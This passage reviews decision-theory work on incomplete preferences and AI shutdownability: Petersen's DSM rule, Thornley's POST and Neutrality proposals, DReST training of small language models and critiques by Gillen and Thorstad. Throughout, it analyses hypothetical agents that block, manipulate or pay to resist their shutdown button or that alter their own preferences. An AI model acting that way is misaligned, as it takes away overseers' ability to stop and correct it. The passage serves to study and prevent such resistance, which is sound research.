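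This disagreement is about behaviour, and DSM alone does not settle it in Petersen's favour. Suppose an agent holds A and can pay $50 to swap it for B, leaving it with B-. If B was never available for free, DSM permits the swap, because A and B- are incomparable. Wentworth wanted an agent that reliably refuses such offers.

### Deals between subagents

Wentworth also suspected that the agent's preferences would lead it to manipulate the button. He modelled the agent as two subagents, one that always prefers the button pressed and one that always prefers it unpressed. Each also ranks the outcomes within its favoured case. They could agree to have the button pressed in situations where that is worth a great deal to the first, and to keep it unpressed where that is worth a great deal to the second. Settling on a plan at the start would not prevent this deal, since the subagents could make it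 before the agent chose the plan.

Petersen replied that his results do not rely on subagents, and that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not the same as a committee. He granted that collusion looked like the major initial hurdle to building such an agent out of subagents. Wentworth thought that a single agent would commit in advance to whatever its subagents would have agreed on, but he had not worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked him for a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to following DSM, and said he believed his results ruled one out.

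Another commenter argued that this missed the point, because a DSM agent might have no deal left to make if its plans already include everything the subagents would have negotiated. In this commenter's example, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and can trade A for B and then B for A+. It misses a sure gain if it refuses the first trade, and it does what cooperating subagents would do if it makes both.

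Petersen pointed out that DSM permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory. The commenter answered that the first trade has become mandatory, because the agent may not keep A. The prospect of A+ therefore reliably moves the agent from A to B.

Petersen and the commenter both describe the rule correctly, but they disagree about whether it is enough for the agent's preferential gap to survive. In Petersen's model, only end points count as outcomes, and the agent still has no preference between the two it may reach. It cares about B only as a place to stop or as a step toward A+. The commenter was thinking of cases in which B is a state where someone has pressed the shutdown button. An agent that passes through such a state for a later gain is influencing the button, even if its preferential gap is intact.

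### Building the complete agent instead

Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, asked for a decision tree in which an agent with incomplete preferences does something that no agent with complete preferences would do. Petersen replied that the two kinds of preferences can lead to different predictions. Suppose the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but cannot compare A or A+ with B. From the menu A, A+ and B, it will take A+ or B. An observer could predict this equally well by assuming that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B. But on that assumption, the agent must also prefer B+ to A+, because it prefers B+ to B. The observer would therefore predict that it takes B+ from the menu A+, B and B+. In fact the agent may still take A+, so only a model with incomplete preferences correctly predicts its choices from both menus.

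Gillen asked whether the agent was meant to make these choices one after the other, in which case its preferences should be about the whole series. Petersen therefore gave an example with two steps. The agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both items. It prefers one pair to another if the items can be matched so that it ranks each item in the first pair at least as high as its match in the second, and at least one higher.

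| First pick | Second pick | Permissible under DSM | A complete ranking that leads to this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Yes | Every safari above every scuba trip |
| B+ | A+ | Yes | Whichever trip comes with more money |
| B+ | B | Yes | Every scuba trip above every safari |
| A | B | No | None |

An observer who assumed the agent was indifferent between A and B+ would wrongly rule out B+ followed by B. Petersen added that anyone can find a ranking that fits a choice after the fact, but that predicting the choice from what the agent is like is difficult.

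Gillen agreed that incomplete preferences are very useful for prediction, but he also wanted them to help designers build agents that behave less dangerously than complete ones. He argued that if a complete agent could have done whatever the incomplete agent ends up doing, designers might as well build the complete agent. He later argued more sharply that designers who are content with several complete sets of preferences can pick one themselves, and that DSM merely lets the AI system make that arbitrary choice just before it starts to act.

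Petersen's two-step example supports Gillen. An agent with a complete ranking could choose any of the three permissible pairs. Only A followed by B would reveal incomplete preferences, since no complete ranking puts A at least as high as B+ and B at least as high as A+. DSM forbids that pair because B+ and A+ together are better. So within this tree, the agent avoids a loss by never revealing that its preferences are incomplete. Its choices can reveal this only across separate runs, in which the agent may pick a different plan each time.

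In September 2024, Gillen described a case in which an agent uses shutdown to its own advantage. The agent first learns whether it has been lucky, which has a probability of 90 per cent. It then either shuts itself down (S) or carries on, which leads to L if it was lucky and U if it was not. It prefers L to U and can compare neither with S. Gillen compared two policies:

| Policy | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
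| Shut down half the time, whatever it learns | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always shut down after bad luck, and 44.4% of the time after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Both policies have the same overall chance of shutdown, but the second replaces every U with an L. The second is therefore better however one ranks S against the other outcomes. If both policies are available, DSM forbids the first. Gillen concluded that an agent following DSM would commit itself in advance to pressing its own shutdown button after bad luck.

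DSM does not go quite that far. It also permits the agent always to carry on or always to shut down, whatever it learns, because each plan is best under some way of completing its preferences. But if the agent can randomise as Gillen supposes, DSM does not permit it to shut down at the same rate whatever its luck, unless that rate is zero or one. Nothing here is trammelled under Petersen's definition, since carrying on and shutting down both remain permissible, but an agent that sometimes does one and sometimes the other will make its shutdown depend on its luck.

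## How the result has been used, 2024 to 2026

Petersen's result has been used mainly in Thornley's work on AI agents that accept shutdown. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is about how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button, with "never" counting as a length. Thornley's theorems show why complete preferences cause trouble here. Suppose an agent with complete preferences prefers a long trajectory in which it earns $2 to an equally long one in which it earns $1. It can be indifferent between a given shorter trajectory and at most one of these, so it must have a preference between the shorter trajectory and the other. It therefore cares about when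 it shuts down, which gives it a motive to interfere with the button. A useful agent also distinguishes $3 from $4 and so on, and it can still be indifferent between the shorter trajectory and at most one of these longer ones.

### Indifferent to nothing, silent about timing

Thornley therefore wants agents to have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, and ordinary preferences among trajectories of the same length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). These gaps are much wider than the ones people have. Most travellers would choose the safari if offered a large enough sum, but no sum would make a POST agent prefer a late shutdown to an early one.

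POST covers trajectories whose length is certain, but most real actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. For these he adds Timestep Dominance. One action timestep-dominates another if the agent expects it to go at least as well for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one. The agent must then prefer that action. In his example, an agent that earns money can leave the shutdown button alone or spend resources on blocking it.

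| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Earnings if shutdown is early | $1 | $0 |
| Chance of late shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| Earnings if shutdown is late | $3 | $2 |
| Average earnings | $1.20 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximises average earnings blocks the button. But blocking costs a dollar no matter when shutdown comes, so Timestep Dominance requires the agent not to block it. Thornley's central hypothesis is that all resistance to shutdown involves a similar loss, because it uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

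### What Petersen contributes

Thornley's proposal for keeping AI agents shutdownable relies on POST agents, which have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The proposal fails if agents with such preferential gaps keep losing things they value until they, or their designers, close the gaps. Thornley cites *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to argue that these agents can choose in ways that avoid such losses, and so need not be incompetent.

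Petersen's rule, DSM, does not by itself make an agent accept shutdown. A POST agent has a preferential gap between a guaranteed $1 with early shutdown and a guaranteed $2 with late shutdown, and DSM permits it to choose either, even if it has to block the shutdown button to get the $2. DSM can also permit blocking when the options are gambles, if the agent compares them as Petersen's post assumes, by their average score under each of several scoring functions. Suppose two functions both count dollars, but the first adds 100 points for late shutdown and the second adds 100 points for early shutdown. The first gives Leave an average of 11.2 and Block 91.8, while the second gives Leave 91.2 and Block 11.8. Because the functions rank the two actions in opposite orders, the actions are incomparable, and DSM permits blocking.

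So Timestep Dominance has to be derived another way, and Petersen also showed how. He proved that a general version of it follows from POST and a principle he calls Comparability Class Dominance. The principle sorts trajectories into classes whose members the agent can compare, which under POST means one class for each length. The agent must then prefer one gamble to another if it ranks that gamble at least as high given every class and higher given at least one. Unlike averaging, this principle does not depend on how likely each gamble makes each class.

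### Whether closing the gaps would matter

Thornley conceded that agents following rules like Petersen's act to some extent as if they were closing the gaps in their preferences, and that a wide enough variety of choices would eventually make them behave like agents with complete preferences. He conceded more than Petersen's results require. Under POST, trajectories form the kind of groups that Proposition 9 assumes, so when outcomes are certain, the best possible trajectory of each length stays permissible however many choices the agent has already made.

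Thornley replied to Wentworth that even closing the gaps in the agent's preferences would not lead it to resist shutdown. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent already strictly prefers Leave to Block. Trammelling can make an agent act as if it had a preference where it had a gap, but it does not reverse preferences the agent already has.

The agent might still come to choose Block indirectly. It has a preferential gap between earning $1 before an early shutdown and earning $2 before a late one. If its past choices had led it to favour the second, it might then favour Block, which makes the second likely. Thornley answered that the agent would first have to face a choice between those two outcomes alone, assigning zero probability to others such as $3 with late shutdown. When it later faced Leave and Block, it would have to consider that third outcome possible again, but an agent that updates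 its beliefs on evidence in the standard way never raises a probability from zero.

He presented this as a new idea that he was not yet confident in. If it works, it keeps the agent willing to shut down only where Timestep Dominance applies, so the proposal depends more on that principle than on whether the gaps persist.

Thornley himself raised a further worry, that an agent might close the gaps in its preferences even though DSM makes this unnecessary. An agent has reason to protect its preferences from change, since a changed agent would pursue other things, but it has no such reason to protect its gaps. He suggested that Timestep Dominance would also keep the agent from closing them, because closing a gap uses resources and brings no gain given shutdown at any particular time. Timestep Dominance would only restrain an agent deciding whether to alter itself, so further training by a developer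 could still close the gaps unintentionally.

### Complete preferences in deployment

The gaps in the agent's preferences have a less direct role in the later version of the proposal. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that a competent agent never assigns zero probability to any shutdown time, because no evidence could then raise that probability. Every action it considers therefore leaves every shutdown time possible, and the actions differ only in how likely they make each time and in what the agent achieves.

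Thornley then adds a condition he calls Neutrality, which closely resembles Timestep Dominance. An agent with no preference between shutdown times should not give anything up to make one of them more likely. In the same way, if an ice-cream shop gives you a free cone, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller to bias the wheel.

Neutrality gives no verdict when one action does better given early shutdown and another does better given late shutdown. To make the agent useful in such cases, he derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If uᵢ(X) is the expected utility of action X given shutdown at time i, the agent prefers X to Y whenever

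Σ uᵢ(X) > Σ uᵢ(Y)

where the sum runs over all the possible shutdown times. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. If a dollar counts the same whenever the agent earns it, the first action scores 1 given early shutdown and 1 given late shutdown, for a total of 2. The second scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

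An expected-utility maximiser would weight each term by the probability of that shutdown time given the action. An agent with Neutrality+ uses the same weights whatever it does, so it behaves as though it could not affect when it shuts down, even if it knows that it can.

Thornley points out that such an agent has complete preferences over every choice it will face in deployment. Developers create the gaps in its preferences by training it on choices between shutdown times that are known for certain, and those gaps then lead it to ignore the probability of shutdown when the time is uncertain. This partly matches Gillen's suggestion that designers might as well build an agent with complete preferences, although Thornley's agent is not an expected-utility maximiser.

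The paper cites Petersen's August post among the replies to the view that advanced agents will complete their preferences, and credits him with a separate, unpublished derivation of Neutrality. Its own defence of incomplete preferences appeals to resolute choice. DSM matters mainly for agents with preferential gaps between their available options, and on the paper's account, a deployed agent has no such gaps.

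Ignoring the odds of shutdown makes an agent reckless. For example, an agent might be able to earn $1 by honest work, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or $2 by theft, with a 99 per cent chance. If it cares only about money, it steals, even though early shutdown would cost it nearly all its later earnings. Thornley had argued in 2024 that agents cannot accept shutdown without this drawback. The same payoffs and odds could apply if the first option were disabling the shutdown button and the second were getting on with the job. An agent that cared only about the payoffs and odds and refused to steal would therefore also disable the button. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft as a negative.

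An agent may also block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it. Thornley proposes giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Training language models to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) reported the first experiment. It introduced a reward function called DReST, which gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing lengths at random. The experiment used only very simple agents moving around small grids.

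In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues (2026) used DReST to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long trajectory. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the average probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama, and both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked. On another 500 prompts, the models could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score no matter when shutdown came. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely answer fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama.

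The models had not been trained on uncertain choices of this kind, so the drop supports the prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. But it falls well short of Neutrality, under which the probability of accepting a lower score to influence when shutdown happens would be zero. Llama also generalized more broadly than intended, becoming less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying would raise its score no matter when shutdown came. Both models chose from written options about imagined tasks.

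Cullen and colleagues also trained agents on more varied grids. On new grids, the DReST agents collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for their chosen length, against 67 and 64 per cent for agents with an ordinary reward. The team suggests that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley as a contact author, describes a more realistic way to test for resistance to shutdown. The test inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work. The agent can check whether the request is genuine before it stops or carries on.

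### The cost to users

Those coin scores compare an agent only with others that stop at the same time. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this hides a large loss. In one of his grids, an agent has two steps to collect a coin but can press a button to get three more steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps led to a thousand coins.

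He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and who ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had considered a similar case, from the philosopher James Joyce, about a driver who can pay $10 to stop someone from smashing his windshield. Whether or not the windshield is smashed, the driver would rather have kept the money, but he should still pay. Thornley replies that the driver prefers losing $10 and having an intact windshield to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life.

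That means the agent is not making a mistake by its own standards, but it does not answer Thorstad's complaint that users would often want the agent to keep working. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which they plan to test.

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems justify accepting this drawback. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might also prefer to keep running but stop on request, either because it respects the person asking or because it takes the request as a sign of danger. The theorems assume that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences. Thorstad thinks that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care about defying a request. His reply works for agents with that respect, but Thornley designed POST as a safeguard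 for agents whose training has failed to instil it.

### Money pumps that do not target gaps

Even if Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) protects an agent from money pumps that exploit its incomplete preferences, other money pumps may work on it. A neutral agent violates independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which the agent prefers. Thornley acknowledges this violation and gives examples in which it matters for shutdown.

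In one example, an agent earns $2 and may then earn another $3 if it wins a coin toss. If it loses, it earns nothing more and shuts down late. If it wins, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone shuts it down early, before it can collect the $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that would cut this chance to 20 per cent. Given early shutdown, it has $2 with or without the robot. Given late shutdown, it earns an average of $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot increases the share of late shutdowns in which the agent has won the toss. So the agent builds the robot, and under Neutrality+ it would pay a little to do so. But if it had waited until after it won, it would have refused to pay anything to resist shutdown.

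This resembles Gillen's case of an agent whose choice to shut down depends on its luck. Before the toss, the agent prefers a plan that it will reject if it wins. DSM does not bind the agent to that plan, because DSM never requires an agent to act against its present preferences. Petersen's propositions about uncertainty do not apply either, because they assume that the agent values plans by averaging over their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and such an agent satisfies independence.

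Thornley replies that the agent needs resources to bind itself in advance, and that it won't do so if this takes too many of them. He also considers whether the threat of money pumps might lead the agent to change its preferences. He expects this to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks that a neutral agent would do it in the way that used the fewest, which people would probably notice. The most profitable change would make the agent shut itself down after all but the very best news. Thornley regards this as fairly harmless, though it would make the agent an unreliable worker.

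In January 2026, Elga and Gustafsson's *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* presented another money-pump argument, aimed at people who dislike unknown odds. It describes a bettor faced with two urns of red and black balls. She knows that half the balls in one urn are red, but doesn't know the proportion in the other. She prefers to bet on the urn with the known proportion, whether she is betting on red or on black.

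Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell her whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same from either urn, and so does a bet on black. If they differ, there are two cases:

- She ranks red from the unknown urn at least as high as red from the known urn. Then, whether the colours match or differ, she will no longer prefer the known urn for red, although she prefers it now.
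- She prefers red from the known urn. Since the colours differ, that bet wins exactly when black from the unknown urn wins, so she must also prefer the unknown urn for black. Whether the colours match or differ, she will no longer prefer the known urn for black, although she prefers it now.

Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who foresees such a reversal is open to a money pump. Their two cases cover every possibility only if her preferences are complete after she learns that the colours differ. They assume complete and transitive preferences throughout, and refer to Gustafsson's other work for agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that follows DSM and has a gap between the two bets on red fits neither case. Petersen's propositions assume a single probability for each event, and an agent with such beliefs could not prefer the known urn for both colours.

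The link between foreseen reversals and money pumps is a bigger problem for Thornley's neutral agent. Before the coin toss, that agent prefers a plan to pay for resistance if it wins over a plan not to pay. After a win it prefers not to pay, and after a loss both plans have the same outcome. Its preferences in deployment are also complete and transitive, as Elga and Gustafsson require.
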